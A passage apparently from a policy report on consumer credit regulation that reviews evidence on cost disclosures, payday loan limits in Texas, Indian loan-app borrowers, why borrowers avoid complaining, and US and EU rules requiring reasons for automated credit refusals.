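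Debt did not fall consistently, either after six monthly statements with the new graphic or nine months after separate letters and emails. In a follow-up survey with a very low response rate, 96 percent of respondents who had received no message underestimated how long repayment would take if they paid only the minimum. People who had received a message made smaller errors on average, but this modest improvement in understanding was not enough to make them pay more.

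The same researchers describe a related trial by Guttman-Kenney and others with a stronger nudge, meaning a change to how a choice appears that leaves every option open. It changed which automatic payments people signed up for, so a regulator that counted only sign-ups would have called the trial a success. But people's debts stayed the same because they offset the change elsewhere. Someone who sets up a larger automatic payment can, for instance, stop making extra payments by hand.

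The over-limit rule also left customers free to choose, since they could still agree to the fee. It accounted for over half of the savings for customers with low scores. Banks went on approving many purchases that exceeded the limit but stopped charging for them. The rule seems to have worked because most people do nothing when a bank asks them to decide something, and under the new rule customers who did nothing paid no fee. Inattention, which weakens disclosure, probably made this rule more effective.

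### Texas: a warning from the state and limits from two cities

Starting in January 2012, Texas required payday lenders to give every customer a new form before each loan. The form combined the three messages from the envelope trial. One example shows a $300 loan costing $391.50 to repay after two weeks and $860.71 after three months. Wang and Burke (2021), in *The Effects of Disclosure and Enforcement on Payday Lending in Texas*, estimated the form's effect by comparing Texas with states that did not change their payday laws over the same twelve months. They used loan records that the CFPB had collected from several large lenders.

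The dollar amount of payday lending fell by 13 percent relative to the other states. This is close to the 11 percent fall in borrowing that Bertrand and Morse had found, even though lenders in a real market have good reason to play down a warning or persuade customers to ignore it. The decline built up over about four months and did not reverse within the six months of data. It came almost entirely from people taking fewer loans, since the average loan hardly shrank. Prices did not change, and neither did the share of loans that borrowers renewed or failed to repay.

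Critics of the industry had expected little from the state's form, and officials in Austin and Dallas wanted stricter rules. Both cities limited each payday loan to 20 percent of the borrower's gross monthly income. They also required borrowers to repay at least a quarter of the original loan at each renewal, so that three renewals would clear it. The city rules and the state's form took legal effect on the same day in January.

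For months, loans in both cities looked the same as before, while lenders sued and the cities had trouble setting up enforcement. Austin began enforcing its rule on May 1. Lending dropped that week and ended up 61 percent lower than at other Texas stores. Dallas began on June 17, and lending there fell by 44 percent, but this figure is much less certain because the data end two weeks later. Both declines were in addition to the effect of the state's disclosure form, which also applied to the comparison stores.

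The loan records also show how far lenders complied. In 2011, between 43 and 50 percent of loans in the two cities would have broken the income limit. Once enforcement began, the share was 10 percent in Austin and 28 percent in Dallas. Under the repayment rule, 79 percent of renewals in Dallas still fell short, compared with 31 percent in Austin. The fine was $500 a day in both cities, but Austin had hired one full-time employee to audit lenders and follow up on complaints, while Dallas had added the job to existing staff's duties.

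Both cities started by explaining the rules to lenders rather than punishing them, so the market changed without many fines. Lenders responded when they believed that someone would check. This fits Bovens's view that a firm is accountable if it faces the possibility of a penalty, but from January to April that possibility existed only on paper, and lenders treated it that way.

Enforcement matters for disclosure as well. Wang and Burke cite work by Stango and Zinman on a period when the government enforced the Truth in Lending Act less strictly against some lenders. The gap widened between the prices paid by borrowers who tend to underestimate interest rates and by those who don't.

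### Why less lending is not the same as better off

The city limits reduced loan volume three to five times as much as the form did, but this doesn't show that they were three to five times as good, because part of the fall in Austin and Dallas comes from counting each renewal as a new loan. Suppose a man borrows $400 and renews three times before paying it off. The records show four loans of $400, or $1,600 in total. Under the Dallas rule he would borrow $400, then $300, $200 and $100, or $1,000 in total. Lending would fall by 37.5 percent, although he needed the same $400 at the start and was in debt for just as long. Wang and Burke estimate that the rules, applied to the loans of 2011, would have cut lending by 45 percent in Austin and 51 percent in Dallas even if borrowers and lenders had changed nothing else.

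It is unclear whether this man is better off. At the typical Texas fee of $20 per $100, he pays $200 in fees instead of $320, but he has to find an extra $100 every payday, which may mean missing the rent. Research on whether payday loans in general help or hurt borrowers is mixed. Wang and Burke list four studies that find benefits, four that find harm and three that find no effect.

These results support different conclusions about borrowers' welfare. People who were put off by the Texas form had seen true information and decided against the loan, which is a fairly good sign that they preferred to do without it. A cap also stops people who understood the cost and still wanted the money, but a form doesn't help borrowers who know the loan is a bad deal and have no alternative. The CARD Act result is the easiest to call a gain for borrowers, because they paid less and their credit limits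 and balances did not fall.

### Where disclosure has the best chance

Wang and Burke suggest that disclosure worked in Texas partly because a payday loan is a simple product. The borrower gets a fixed sum and owes a fixed fee on a known date, so a short form can cover nearly everything that matters. A credit card has several interest rates and fees, and its cost depends on what the customer does each month, so any single number leaves most of this out. A card lender that loses income on the disclosed rate or fee can also recover it through many others.

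Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, though. A savings account is at least as simple as a payday loan, and most savers ignored a better offer from their own bank.

The difference may lie in what people had to do to act on the disclosure. Payday borrowers in Texas had not yet committed to the loan and could walk out if they disliked what they read. Savers had to start a task they had not planned. The cardholders in Mexico and the UK already owed the money, so they had to find cash they may not have had. Disclosure should therefore work best when the cost fits in a line or two, the person has not yet committed, and turning the offer down takes no effort. A loan app that approves people within seconds and spreads its charges over several screens fails at least the first of these conditions.

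The format of a disclosure can also affect rich and poor people differently. Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Paper on how disclosure's effects vary by consumer income*, ran experiments in which 3,502 people chose between gift cards with different fees and waiting times. When the key terms were prominent, people made far fewer plain mistakes, such as picking a card that was worse in every way. But when people had to choose between getting the money sooner and keeping more of it, prominent terms made low-income participants more likely than high-income ones to choose expensive immediate access, even when fees took as much as 40 percent of the card's value. Financially vulnerable participants also reported feeling more stressed.

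The researchers think that reminders of cost can push people who are short of money to focus on the present, and that ordinary rational choice does not easily explain the pattern. Some of these choices may have been reasonable, since paying for speed can make sense when the electricity is about to be cut off. In the Texas data, by contrast, borrowing fell in every income group, with no clear trend from poorest to richest. Gift cards in an experiment are also quite different from a loan that someone needs this week, so the experimental result is better read as a reason to test disclosures separately on low-income borrowers than as proof that clear terms harm them.

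### The case against mandated disclosure

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in a 2014 book that mandated disclosure had failed to protect people, and that redesigned "smart" disclosures would fail too. Ben-Shahar restated the argument in a 2017 review for the legal journal Jotwell, calling the Mexican results "devastating" for the idea that good design can make disclosure work. He thinks disclosure fails because the decisions themselves are hard. A short letter about a credit card does not make it easier to decide how to run a household on too little money, and the reader has dozens of other notices to deal with. He adds that people who borrow too much usually know it, and that low-income borrowers lack money, which disclosure cannot provide.

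Most of the evidence fits this account well. The UK cardholders understood more but did not pay more, and even savers with time and money to spare mostly ignored the letters.

In Texas, a mandatory disclosure form reduced borrowing by 13 percent statewide, in a market with many poor and hurried customers, and lenders did not manage to undo the effect. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim, that disclosure does not change what people do. Ben-Shahar also overstates the Mexican result when he reads it as proof that the messages affected no important decision. The high-risk message cut late payment by about 8 percent, though only briefly.

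The evidence still supports a weaker version of the thesis. The great majority of Texas borrowers received the form, whether or not they read it, and borrowed anyway. Payday loans are also about the most favorable case for disclosure in consumer credit, so the result gives little reason to expect as large an effect from a form about credit cards. If a form costs almost nothing to print, a 13 percent effect is well worth having, but lawmakers would be mistaken to treat the form as a substitute for a limit they would otherwise have passed.

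### The case against direct limits

Opponents of direct limits often argue that costs will just move to other charges. The American Bankers Association said this about the CARD Act, and even some supporters of regulation worried about it. The earlier model of hidden fees supports the argument, because fee income in that model pays for lower headline prices, which would rise if a law limited the fee. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a fee limit can reduce what people pay overall only if competition is imperfect and customers overlook part of the fee.

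Their data suggest that both conditions held for credit cards. They looked for higher interest charges, higher fees of other kinds and lower credit limits, and found none. Their best estimate is that banks recovered none of borrowers' savings through interest, but it is imprecise enough that banks could have recovered up to 61 percent, leaving borrowers with more than a third. The study covers less than two years after the law took effect, and banks may have found new fees later. In other markets, limits on one charge have led to increases in others. The researchers cite a study by Kay and others, which found that banks made up about 30 percent of what they lost to a limit on debit card charges. Wang and Burke cite Melzer and Schroeder, who found that caps on interest rates for car loans left buyers no better off because other costs rose.

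Limits can also end lending. In the example from the previous section, a risky borrower repays a loan of 100 with probability 0.80. Competing lenders charge her 125, just enough to cover their costs, so a cap of 120 would leave her without a loan. A lender without rivals charges her 150 and would still expect a profit of 4 under a cap of 130. A cap can therefore protect borrowers in a concentrated market but shut them out in a competitive one. Real caps have shut people out. According to Bertrand and Morse, the interest allowed under a 36 percent rate cap does not even cover a payday lender's losses from default, so laws that set such a cap effectively ban payday lending.

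Whether a ban helps borrowers depends on what they do next. Wang and Burke cite two studies in which bans led to more overdrafts and bounced checks, and a third in which borrowers switched to other expensive loans. In their own study, they found no increase in lending at payday stores within 20 miles of Austin or Dallas, but they could not observe other kinds of borrowing.

A numerical limit can also be as ineffective as disclosure if lenders can choose which legal category they fall into. Texas had rules on payday loan rates from 2001, but lenders avoided them by arranging loans through banks in other states. When federal regulators stopped this in 2005, lenders registered as "credit access businesses", which charge a fee for setting up a cheap loan from someone else. The average payday loan in Texas had an APR of about 508 percent in 2011 and 2012.

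Limits can still be a good idea, but someone has to monitor both the total cost and access to credit after a limit takes effect, and enforcement needs a budget. The case for a limit is strongest when customers overlook a fee and the lenders charging it face little competition.

### What carries over to explanations of decisions

Cost disclosure works because it reaches borrowers while they can still decline the loan, whereas a refused applicant has no offer to decline. The 13 percent fall in Texas lending reduced lenders' income, but even an explanation that persuades every refused applicant costs the lender nothing unless it leads to a correction, a complaint or a lawsuit. The Texas result therefore gives no reason to expect that explanations will discipline lenders through the market.

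A person who has just been refused a car loan is probably more attentive to an explanation than a cardholder sorting the mail is to a cost disclosure. The explanation also concerns her own case, so she may catch an error in it. The trials in this section tested none of this, so their small effects do not show that people ignore reasons for a refusal.

These trials are more informative about advice for next time. Bertrand and Morse's envelopes reached borrowers just after they had taken a loan, and still affected whether they took another. An explanation could influence a second application in the same way. But when Teresa learns that her card balance is too close to its limit, she has to find money to pay it down, much like the cardholders in Mexico and the UK. Most people in those trials did not, and there is no obvious reason why a refusal letter would do better. Reasons that an applicant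 can address with a phone call or a signature should change more behavior than reasons that require savings. A form to dispute an error should work better if the lender fills in most of it beforehand.

The UK card trials show that people can understand more and act no differently, so asking applicants whether an AI lender's explanation was clear would not necessarily show whether it helped them. A better test would follow refused applicants who received an explanation for a year and count how many corrected an error, reapplied successfully or got a cheaper loan elsewhere, compared with people who received a refusal without one.

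Direct limits could also apply to a lender's decisions. A rule could forbid the lender to use a certain kind of data, or require a person to review refusals that rest on disputed records. Such rules would protect applicants who never read the explanation. Like the limits in Austin, they would work only if someone outside the lender could check its records and the lender expected such checks.

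## Why informed borrowers may still not complain

Austin's loan limits worked because the city paid someone to check lenders' records. Where nobody checks them, a regulator depends largely on borrowers to report what went wrong. Explanations should help borrowers do this, but a borrower who understands exactly how a lender wronged her may still keep quiet because she expects to need that lender again.

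### What a complaint costs

Suppose Teresa finally gets a small loan from an app that lends to people with thin credit files. She repays on time, but the app's software charges her a $50 late fee. If she weighs only her own gains and losses, she will complain when

p × g > c + q × L.

On the left, p is the chance that the complaint succeeds and g is what she gets if it does. On the right, c is the time and trouble of complaining, q is the chance that the app stops lending to her because she complained, and L is how much more its future loans are worth to her than her next best source of money.

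Let g be 50, c 5, q 0.1 and L 300. A complaint then costs her 5 + 0.1 × 300 = 35. At first she has no idea why she owes the fee and puts her chance of success at 0.05, so her expected gain is 2.5. The app then explains that its system recorded her payment two days late. Her bank statement shows otherwise, so her chance of success rises to 0.30 and her expected gain to 15. Her expected gain is now six times as large but still less than half the cost of complaining, so she pays the fee.

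Another customer with the same wrong fee has an equally good offer from a different lender. For him L is zero, so a complaint costs only 5. He would not have complained before the explanation either, because he could expect to gain only 2.5, but the explanation raises his expected gain to 15, so he complains.

With these numbers, the explanation leads anyone whose L is below 100 to complain. Teresa would complain only if her chance of success were above 70 percent. An effortless complaint form would not change her decision, because her expected loss from retaliation would still be 30. Cutting the chance of retaliation from 10 percent to 3 percent would change it, because her total expected loss from complaining would fall to 14.

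The numbers are invented, and few people would do this calculation before deciding whether to complain. The decision depends on what the borrower believes about p and q, so customers can be afraid to complain even if the lender has never punished anyone for it. Automated decisions make this fear hard to dispel, because if the app turns Teresa down next spring, she can't tell whether her complaint affected the decision. A credible assurance that the lending model ignores complaints might help her more than a better explanation of the fee.

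A regulator could test this by having a lender send explanations to a random half of the customers it charges a fee. Complaints should rise mainly among people who have other offers. If they rise just as much among people who have none, fear of losing access is probably less important than the example suggests. Until someone runs such a test, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that a lender treats people well, especially if its customers cannot borrow elsewhere.

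### Need, lock-in and gratitude

A borrower can depend on a lender for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The simplest reason is that the borrower needs money and has no good alternative. If the next best option is to go to a moneylender or leave the electricity bill unpaid, L is large, and it would stay large even if every lender had the same data.

Lock-in is a separate problem, in which other lenders might be glad to have the borrower but only her current lender knows how well she repays. In the earlier example of safe and risky borrowers, suppose a lender learns from the first loan which kind each customer is. If every customer comes back for a second loan, the lender has the same advantage as the one informed lender in that example, and expects to make almost 20 on each safe customer, or about 10 per new customer on average. Lenders competing for new customers will give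 up that 10 in advance, which lowers the first repayment from 113.6 to about 102. The safe customer gets a bargain on the first loan, then pays about 21 more than her risk justifies on the second.

Sharpe (1989), in *Asymmetric information, bank lending, and implicit contracts*, models banks that profit from lending to older business customers because they know more about them, and so compete for new ones at rates that initially lose money. A bank with a reputation for fair treatment could avoid this by promising not to exploit its old customers. Rajan (1992), in *Insiders and Outsiders*, adds that a well-informed bank gains bargaining power over a firm's profits once a project is under way. Borrowers may also stay because they know too little about other lenders. In Niinimaki's (2015) model, a borrower stays with a bank that charges more for fear that the next one will be even worse.

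These theories are about business loans, and so is most of the evidence. *Informational Frictions and the Credit Crunch* (Darmouni, 2020) studies large corporate loans in the United States. Lenders use private information to decide which borrowers to drop, so firms looking for a new lender tend to be worse risks. This effect seems too small to explain the credit crunch of 2007 to 2009. Lock-in may be even weaker for households whose lenders report to a credit bureau, and stronger for people whose only good repayment record is with one lending app.

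Gratitude and shame affect other parts of the sum. A borrower who thinks the lender did her a favor may not see the fee as a wrong or think she has anything to claim back. One who is ashamed of having borrowed has to admit to the loan in order to complain, which adds to c. Sharing her repayment record with other lenders would weaken lock-in but would not reduce her shame.

### Users of Indian loan apps

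Ramesh and colleagues provide the most detailed account of borrowers in this position. They interviewed 29 people, mostly from the Indian states of Karnataka and Tamil Nadu, who had used instant-loan apps. They recruited some through a research agency and others through referrals from participants. The phone and video interviews averaged 55 minutes, and each participant received 1,500 rupees (about $20). Nineteen had low or lower-middle incomes, and the other ten had middle incomes. All had lost significant income during the pandemic, and many supported households of four or five people.

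The participants' other options were poor. Banks asked for documents that several participants lacked, and relatives either refused to lend or gave unwelcome advice along with the money. One participant had borrowed 2,000 rupees from a local lender who charged 500 in interest for a month and harassed him for repayment. An app then gave him three months to repay and charged 300 rupees in interest. The apps were expensive, but people in this position had good reason to value them.

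The apps often took 20 to 25 percent of the loan in fees before paying it out, and also charged interest of 15 to 35 percent. Someone who borrowed 10,000 rupees with a 25 percent fee would receive 7,500 and owe a third more than that, even before interest. One woman called the charges for missed payments "perfectly fine", given the advantages.

Repeat customers got discounts, better terms and higher limits. One app started with 500 rupees and went up to 1,000 after repayment. Others presented the limit as a level to unlock, as in a video game. One participant who owed 10,000 rupees was shown a limit of 200,000 and suspected that the app was using it to get him to repay. Another had loans from four apps at once, because she borrowed from friends to repay one app and from the next app to repay the friends. In Sharpe's theory old customers pay more, whereas these borrowers reported better terms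 over time. A rising limit still increases L, because a borrower who falls out with the app loses the higher limit.

Many apps also asked for access to contacts, photos, location and financial text messages. Some participants felt uneasy about this but agreed anyway. One compared it to pledging papers for a home loan or gold for a gold loan. Some saw the request as a test of honesty that only someone who meant to cheat would refuse.

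This form of collateral let lenders punish people. Some lenders pursued debts as small as 2,000 rupees, about $27, with repeated calls, legal threats and visits to borrowers' homes. They also guessed from borrowers' contact lists who was close to them, sometimes wrongly, and harassed those people too. One participant lost friends and a job after a lender sent his photo and loan details to people he knew, and he attempted suicide. For borrowers like him, L understates the risk, because a lender with their contacts can do much worse than refuse the next loan.

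Very few participants criticized the apps. Some were delighted to join the study because they hoped to use it to thank the loan companies. One said users "cannot find fault with the app" because it helped when everyone else had abandoned them. When an app rejected one woman without giving a reason, she decided she must have made a typing mistake. When participants suspected unfair treatment, they tended to work around it. One woman borrowed through her husband's phone because she guessed his salary and spending would earn a higher limit.

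Ramesh and colleagues conclude that this self-blame lets powerful companies avoid accountability. The interviews make that plausible, but they cannot show how common it is among the millions who use such apps. The sample was small and came partly through personal contacts, and the lead interviewer's caste and class may have affected what participants would tell her. The study also has no comparison group of borrowers with better options, so it cannot separate dependence from other reasons for staying quiet, such as the religious duty to repay that one participant mentioned.

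The researchers also did not test how borrowers respond to an explanation. One might well have helped the woman who blamed her typing. If the notice had said that the app rejected her for low income, she would at least have known that she had typed correctly. The interviews therefore leave open the possibility that explanations help most with self-blame and least with need.

### Payday borrowers who knew what was coming

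Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, tested whether payday borrowers in Indiana realize what they are getting into. In early 2019 they surveyed customers at 41 stores of a large lender, asking how likely each one was to take out another payday loan within eight weeks. They checked the answers against a state database of all payday loans.

Of the 13,191 people who borrowed at these stores on survey days, 1,205 gave usable answers. On average they estimated a 70 percent chance that they would borrow again, and 74 percent of the control group borrowed again. People who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the past six months, roughly a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance by 20 percentage points. The other three quarters, who had more experience, were right on average.

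Experts had expected quite different results. Before releasing them, the researchers surveyed 103 economists, regulators and others who knew the field, and told them that about 70 percent of borrowers would borrow again. On average, the experts thought borrowers would estimate that figure at 40 percent.

The borrowers also wanted to borrow less than they expected to. The researchers measured this by offering some of them $100 if they stayed out of payday debt for eight weeks. This offer amounts to a gift of $100 plus a $100 charge for borrowing. Borrowers thought it would lower their chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 percent, so they could expect the charge to cost them about $60, which leaves the offer worth about $40. But when they chose between the offer and various guaranteed sums, they valued it at $52 on average. Risk cannot explain the extra $12, because the same people disliked risk,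 valuing an even chance of $100 at only $42. They seem to have been willing to pay for an incentive not to borrow.

The offer had little effect. J-PAL's research summary *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions* reports that 70 percent of those who received it borrowed again. These borrowers predicted their ordinary behavior well but badly misjudged how they would respond to something new. Complaining to a lender is also new to most people, so a borrower can know exactly what her loans cost and still have little idea of her chances if she disputes a fee.

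These results make it hard to argue that payday lenders survive mainly by deceiving people, since most customers foresee the repeat borrowing that critics call a debt trap. They make it equally hard to argue that information will stop repeat borrowing, because the experienced borrowers already knew the most important fact about their own loans and still came back. Information helps the inexperienced quarter more, which fits with the fall in borrowing after Texas introduced its disclosure form.

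Allcott and colleagues then used their estimates to model the effects of different rules. The table shows how much borrowers would benefit from payday loans under each rule, as a percentage of what people with perfect self-control would gain under the existing $500 loan limit. The two versions of the model differ in how strongly demand for loans responds to price.

| Rule | First version | Second version |
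|---|---|---|
| Existing $500 limit | 95.9 | 88.8 |
| Limit lowered to $400 | 88.7 | 80.4 |
| $500 limit, and borrowers must repay by the third payday | 97.4 | 92.8 |
| Payday ban, after which people borrow elsewhere at a 25 percent fee instead of 15 | 90.3 | 74.6 |

The ban harms borrowers because it takes away loans that were mostly informed choices. The limit on repeat borrowing helps a little because it makes people repay sooner, as they say they want to. The researchers advise against relying on the exact figures. In simulations where people's ability to repay varies more sharply from one payday to the next, even the repeat limit does harm. Borrowers were also lukewarm about the limit. Although 54 percent very much wanted extra motivation to avoid payday debt, only 28 percent thought that a law against borrowing more than three paydays in a row would be good for them.

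The model also assumes reasonable competition and no hidden fees, so we can learn little from it about lenders who harass people. But it does help show how large L can be. If payday loans are worth so much to borrowers that a ban would hurt them, borrowers also have a lot to lose by antagonizing the only lender who will accept them.

Limited self-control makes everyone a little less likely to complain, because a complaint takes effort today and the refund comes later. The main estimates imply that borrowers give future gains and losses about three quarters of the weight they give to present ones. For Teresa, the value of the expected refund falls from 15 to about 11. The cost of complaining also falls, from 35 to about 27, because any loss of access would come later too. She still pays the fee, and the customer with another offer still complains.

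### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers can respond when a firm treats them badly, leaving (exit) and complaining (voice). He expected voice to matter more where exit is difficult, since people who can't leave have no other way to put pressure on the firm. On that reasoning, Teresa should complain more than the customer with another offer.

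Teresa complains less because the lender can also exit, by refusing to lend to her. A railway or a school will usually keep serving someone who complains, but a lender makes a new decision each time she applies. L is what she would lose if the lender refused. Hirschman also pointed out that a complaint is more likely to succeed when the customer could credibly leave. Teresa can't, so in a more realistic version of the example her chance of success would be lower as well.

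Hirschman also noticed that when exit is easy, the customers who care most about quality may leave first, and the firm then stops hearing from them. In the example, leaving does not bring back the $50, so the customer with another offer has reason to complain even if he also leaves. But if his grievance were a high rate on the next loan, he could borrow elsewhere without complaining, and the lender would hear from neither customer.

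Hirschman thought that loyalty often helps, because people who are attached to an organization stay and try to improve it. The Indian borrowers were attached to their apps, but many showed it by defending the lender. One man would not recommend his app to anyone who didn't intend to pay its high fees, because he thought the fees paid the staff's salaries.

### What India now requires of digital lenders

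India's central bank had only recently begun to pay attention to loan apps when Ramesh and colleagues' participants were borrowing. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) has since consolidated its digital lending rules and added new ones. The rules cover banks and the non-bank finance companies behind many apps, and make the lender fully liable for what the app's operator does.

Several of the rules address problems described in the interviews. Apps may no longer read a borrower's contact list, call logs or media files, which removes the main tool for harassing friends and relatives. Lenders may not raise a credit limit unless the borrower explicitly asks. A borrower who regrets a loan has at least one day to return it without a penalty, although the lender may keep a "reasonable" processing fee. If that fee were close to 20 percent of the loan, few borrowers could afford to return it.

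Other rules make borrowers less dependent on a single lender. An app that works with several lenders must show all the matching offers with their yearly cost. Lenders must also report every digital loan to a credit bureau, so a good record with one app can help a borrower get a loan from another. But this shared record also makes it harder for people who have fallen behind to borrow. One of the interviewed borrowers already had a low credit score, and nobody would lend to him.

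Borrowers can now complain through the app, and if the lender rejects the complaint or does not reply within 30 days, they can go to the central bank's ombudsman. This lowers c and probably raises p. But none of these protections stops a lender from refusing the next loan to someone who complained, and in Teresa's case that risk made up 30 of the 35.

The rules also cover only lenders that the Reserve Bank of India regulates, and some people in the study had borrowed from lenders they could not identify. The central bank publishes a list of the apps that lenders report to it, but does not verify the entries. In November 2025 it issued broader directions for non-bank lenders, with a chapter on digital lending, and it updated them in July 2026.

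The Reserve Bank of India's *Conduct of Regulated Entities in Recovery of Loans* (2026) sets rules on debt collection that take effect on January 1, 2027. Kumar (2026) reports in *RBI curbs coercive loan recovery practices* that collectors may not threaten or publicly humiliate borrowers or their relatives, friends and co-workers. Banks may not disable a borrower's phone unless they financed it. These rules limit collection practices directly, so if the central bank enforces them, they can protect a borrower who would never file a complaint.

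### Complaining as a group

If complaining is too risky for one borrower, perhaps many borrowers can complain together, or someone else can complain for them. Suppose the app has charged 1,000 customers the same wrong $50 fee, and a consumer group can bring a case at a cost of $5,000. With a 30 percent chance of success, the expected refund is $15,000. The group doesn't borrow from the app, so it can't lose access to loans. It also probably has a better chance of success than Teresa, because 1,000 identical errors are harder to dismiss than one bank statement.

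Someone still has to pay the $5,000. Each customer could contribute $5 in return for an expected refund of $15, but she would also get the refund if the others paid and she didn't. If everyone reasons this way, nobody pays. The group therefore needs public money, donations or a share of the refund, which in this example would have to be at least a third.

Ramesh and colleagues recommend collective action for a related reason. The borrowers they met were ashamed of their bad experiences and unlikely to tell anyone about them, so each could keep believing that she was at fault. The researchers suggest anonymous online spaces where users can compare experiences and organize. Their models are Protibadi, a system for mobilizing support against sexual harassment in Bangladesh, and Turkopticon, which helps people who do small online jobs hold their clients to account. They also want companies and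 governments to help advocacy groups build tools for consumer advocates.

The study did not test this proposal on borrowers. Anonymity should reduce shame and the fear of retaliation, but it makes refunds difficult because the lender has to know whose account to credit. A representative can avoid this problem by requesting refunds for everyone who paid the fee, including people who never complained.

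Representation works well for errors that many people share, but it does much less for someone who has a stranger's unpaid bill in her file and has to complain for herself. A rule against retaliation would help her more, provided that an outsider can check the lender's later decisions to see whether it refused complainants more often than similar people who had not complained.

Teresa's notice about the late payment was not enough to make her complain, but a consumer group could still use it as evidence if she passed it on. A group that relies on borrowers to volunteer their notices will hear mostly from people with little to lose. To find out what happened to other borrowers, it would need the lender's own records.

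## The right to reasons for a credit refusal

Laws require the notices that a consumer group could collect from borrowers. Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give refused applicants the reasons for the refusal. The European Union has added rights to an explanation and a human review, and a similar Colorado law takes effect on January 1, 2027. These laws differ mainly in whether the applicant has to ask for an explanation and what she can challenge once she has it.

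### What a US lender must say

When the large bank turned Teresa down, it had to give her an adverse action notice, as US lenders must when they refuse an applicant. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which implements it. The bank had 30 days from receiving her complete application to notify her. The notice had to either state the bank's reasons or tell her that she had 60 days to request them.

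The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, summarized the standard in a letter to Congress. The lender must give specific principal reasons for the refusal, and these must describe factors it actually considered or scored. It can't just say that the applicant missed the passing score or fell short of the lender's internal policies.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, though most applicants would want to know. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how long would have been enough. But it must give the true reason even when the connection to repayment is obscure, as in the commentary's example of the age of the applicant's car. If the online platform's model marked Teresa down mainly for having no degree, her notice has to mention education.

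An applicant who doesn't get valid reasons can sue for her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and regulators can also act. But ECOA does not require a lender to reconsider a lawful refusal. It also gives Teresa no right to reasons if she asks for $4,000 and accepts a counteroffer of $2,000 at a higher rate. The lack of a right to reasons in that case is a fairly large gap, because a lender with few rivals can do much of its harm through the price it charges.

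### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a refusal rests even partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. The lender must name the company that supplied the report, and state any credit score it used and the main factors behind that score. It must also tell the applicant that she can dispute errors in her file and get a free copy if she asks within 60 days. Once she disputes an error, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. If Teresa's file contains another woman's unpaid bill, she can use this right to dispute it.

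Enforcement of the notice requirement is patchy. According to the National Consumer Law Center, missing or defective FCRA notices were among the top violations that the Federal Reserve found in 2022 at the state banks it examines. Many courts have held that a 2003 amendment to the law bars individuals from suing over a missing notice. Individuals can still sue a credit bureau that mishandles a dispute.

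The FCRA does not require companies to give reasons for their decisions. This gap matters most outside lending, where ECOA doesn't apply. A bank can close someone's checking account without saying why. In 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people whose accounts it had wrongly frozen or closed between 2011 and 2016, largely because of an automated fraud detection system. Those customers got their money because a regulator investigated, years after the first freezes.

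### Rent and employment records

An applicant's FCRA rights also depend on where the lender got its data. For example, someone refused over a rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained it, according to PYMNTS' article on Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr's warning about rent and employment records. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that Barr, in a speech in Milan on November 16, 2026, called for reducing the risk that AI "reinforces biases in consumer lending".

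Suppose the platform refuses Teresa credit because her two-year record of rent payments is too short. If it bought the record from a company that compiles such data for lenders, she can learn the company's name, see the file and dispute it. If her landlord supplied the record directly, she can ask the lender what kind of information it relied on, but she has no bureau file to request. If she uploaded her own bank statements and the model identified the rent payments, she is entitled only to the reasons ECOA requires the lender to give.

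She could not learn from any of these notices whether the record is a proxy for something the lender is forbidden to use. People who have recently moved to the country tend to have short US rental histories, and ECOA forbids discrimination by national origin. A notice that cites "length of rental history" could be accurate and still not reveal this link, because the pattern appears only across many applicants. In 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact, which means a neutral-looking practice's disproportionate harm to a protected group, from Regulation B. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Risks Defanging Fair Lending Enforcement as AI Use Grows* (2025) covers the proposal that led to this change.

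### The CFPB's circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB addressed AI in two circulars, which explain how it interprets existing law. In the first, from May 2022, it said that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason on the ground that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". A lender that can't give accurate reasons for a model's refusals therefore can't lawfully use that model to refuse credit.

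The second circular, from September 2023, covered the checklist of sample reasons that comes with Regulation B. Lenders had been treating the list as a safe choice, but a model that uses alternative data may refuse people for reasons that aren't on it. The circular's examples are quite close to Teresa's case. If an algorithm rejects someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops should say more than "purchasing history".

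On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars in a bulk withdrawal of 67 guidance documents. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that the CFPB would continue reviewing the documents. The National Consumer Law Center still described both circulars as rescinded in August 2026. It argues that their reasoning remains sound because the CFPB did not withdraw them on their merits.

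That argument seems right for the 2022 circular, which mostly restated the law. ECOA and Regulation B still make no exception for complicated models. Losing the 2023 circular probably matters more, because "specific" is a vague word. A lender that gives "insufficient income" as its reason, when the real reason was that the applicant is a dental assistant, can now argue that this was specific enough, and its main regulator no longer has a public position on the question.

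### Who has to explain a score in Europe

A US lender owes the applicant reasons even when it relied on a score it did not build. The FCRA notice must state that the credit bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. In December 2023 the EU's highest court took a different approach in a case about Schufa, Germany's leading credit bureau.

A woman who had been refused a loan asked Schufa what data it held about her and how it had scored her. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions made by software alone that seriously affect a person. The question was whether Schufa had made such a decision.

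The court held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law would have a gap, because the bureau would know how the score worked but owe no explanation, while the lender would owe one but might not know. The GDPR allows automated decisions of this kind only in limited cases, such as when a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can insist that a human get involved, state their view and contest the result.

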